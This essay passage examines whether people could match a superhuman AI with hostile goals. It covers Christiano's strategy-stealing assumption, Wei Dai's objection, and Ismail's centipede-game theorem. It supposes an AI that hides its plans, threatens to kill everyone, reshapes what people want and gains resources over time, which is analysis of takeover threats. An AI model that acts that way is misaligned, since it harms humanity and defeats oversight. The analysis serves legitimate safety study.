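Organisations are slow to install security fixes. The American telecommunications company Verizon reported in 2024 that they took about 55 days after a fix was released to repair half of their systems with flaws that attackers were known to be using. Attackers typically began scanning for such flaws within about five days. If repairs proceeded at a steady rate, 94 percent of the vulnerable systems would still be open after five days. About 8 percent were still open after a year, far more than a steady rate would leave, because some owners hardly ever update anything.

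The WannaCry worm of May 2017 shows that defenders who are months late in repairing a flaw may still find a quick way to limit an attack. The US National Security Agency had reportedly kept the flaw that the worm used secret for more than five years, and Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before the attack. The worm still infected over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Within hours, a British researcher found a web address that the worm checked before spreading, and registering it stopped most of the damage. The worm's makers had left that weakness in by mistake, though, and a better planner probably wouldn't.

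### Whether the side with more resources can copy the plan

An opponent can also respond by using the winning plan itself. This is called strategy stealing, after a proof about board games such as Hex, in which an extra piece never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a sure way to win. The first player could place a piece anywhere, then follow the same method as if moving second. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

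Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, applied this idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with hostile or alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much influence. Influence here means something flexible, such as money or computers, that people can later use for whatever they decide they want. If such an AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, people with the other 99 percent could in principle act as 99 groups of the same size, each doing what the AI does, and should end up with about 99 percent of the influence.

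The proof for Hex doesn't apply here, because in Hex nobody has to discover the method or spend time copying it. A delay in copying can matter a great deal. If the AI's plan increases its resources by 10 percent a week while everyone else stands still, its share of the total rises from 1 percent to 1.3 percent in three weeks, reaches 15 percent in thirty, and passes half after about 48. People who copy the plan within a few months lose little, but those who take a year may already have lost the contest.

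Christiano treats the assumption as a tool for argument, and his essay lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build AI systems that pursue human goals, which would leave them with nothing to match the other side's planning. Another is that people are fragile. An AI that doesn't need air or food can threaten to kill everyone, and people can't make the same threat back. An AI might also change what people want by talking to them. In the comments, he added that people may hand resources to such an AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

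The researcher Wei Dai objected in the comments that people may be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they can't understand it. He saw a conflict between respecting a user's wishes, including mistaken ones, and planning well enough to compete. Christiano replied that the AI people use would learn from an even smarter AI, so its judgement of which resources matter would reflect everything a hostile AI knows. People would then not need to understand the plan themselves. This answers the objection only if the smarter AI is on their side, which brings the argument back to the first and largest exception.

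In the real cases, copying failed or took time for different reasons. Rivals couldn't copy Medallion because they couldn't see what it did. Football coaches could read exactly what to do but waited fifteen years to do it. Ukraine found Russia's fibre-optic drones on the battlefield and copied them within about a year. A superhuman planner would presumably choose plans that are hard to see, or that finish before anybody can copy them.

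The assumption also works best when no group can destroy the others. If a small group can cripple a large one in a single strike, the 99 groups get no chance to copy anything. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the fact that humanity now holds all the power and concludes that humanity must make a mistake to lose it for good. This is true in a sense, but failing to foresee a surprise attack would count as such a mistake, and it is a very easy one to make.

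### A theorem about knowing the machine's plan

Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a mathematical argument that people could hold their own against a superhuman machine under certain conditions. He shows that four assumptions contradict one another:

1. The machine is superhuman. It beats a person in at least one game, no person can outperform it in any game, and in every game it can earn at least what people earn on average.
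2. The person has access to the machine's strategy and can consult it at any point, like a chess engine.
3. The person is rational and chooses whatever pays best against that strategy.
4. The machine can't perfectly predict what the person will do.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows as they continue, but whoever stops gets the larger share. The table shows the payoffs in a six-move game.

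| The game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| The first player stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The second player stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The first player stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| The second player stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| The first player stops at move 5 | 6 | 5 |
| The second player stops at move 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | 8 | 7 |

The second player does better by stopping at move 6 than by continuing. The first player can foresee this and should stop at move 5, so the second should stop at move 4, and so on back to the start. Two perfectly logical players would end with 2 and 1. In experiments with this kind of game, people get at least 40 percent of the way through on average, which in a twelve-move game means about 5 points each. (Ismail's own estimate of the human average is nearly twice as high, apparently because he counts only one player's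 moves, but his argument still works if the game has at least twelve.)

A machine that always stopped at once would therefore earn less than people do and wouldn't count as superhuman, so it must sometimes continue. But a person who knows the machine will stop at move 5 can stop at move 4 and get 6 points while the machine gets 3, and the machine can't foresee this. The person's higher score contradicts the first assumption.

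Knowing the machine's strategy helps less if the machine randomises. Suppose the machine moves second and tosses a coin at move 4 to decide whether to stop. The person can stop at move 3 and lead by 4 to 3. He can also continue and stop at move 5 if the machine hasn't stopped, which earns him 4.5 on average and the machine 5.5. A rational person continues and on average finishes behind, so doing well for yourself and beating the machine are different aims. The theorem still holds because Ismail's definition of outperforming requires only that some strategy would put the person ahead, and stopping at move 3 does.

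Ismail also proves that any three of the assumptions are consistent, so the result fails if any one is false. Outside the model, the assumption least likely to hold is access to the machine's strategy. A hostile planner would hide its plans, and even its developers can't reliably read them from the numbers inside a neural network. The fourth assumption is easier to accept because nobody predicts people perfectly, but a planner rarely needs to. Leela wins chess games at a handicap using a rough model of what people usually do.

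Rationality is also a strong requirement in a complicated game, where even someone with a copy of the machine may be unable to work out the best reply. The attack on KataGo shows that it can sometimes be enough to have a copy to practise against. That supports one of Ismail's two recommendations, that selected researchers should have access to work on superhuman machines. (The other is to restrict access to some human data, so that machines can't learn to predict people too well.)

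The theorem probably differs most from a real conflict in how it defines superhuman. A machine that lost every centipede game to a well-informed person would fail Ismail's test, but could still be far better than any general at planning a war. Ismail also notes that his model has only one person and one machine, and omits what happens when several of each compete or cooperate.
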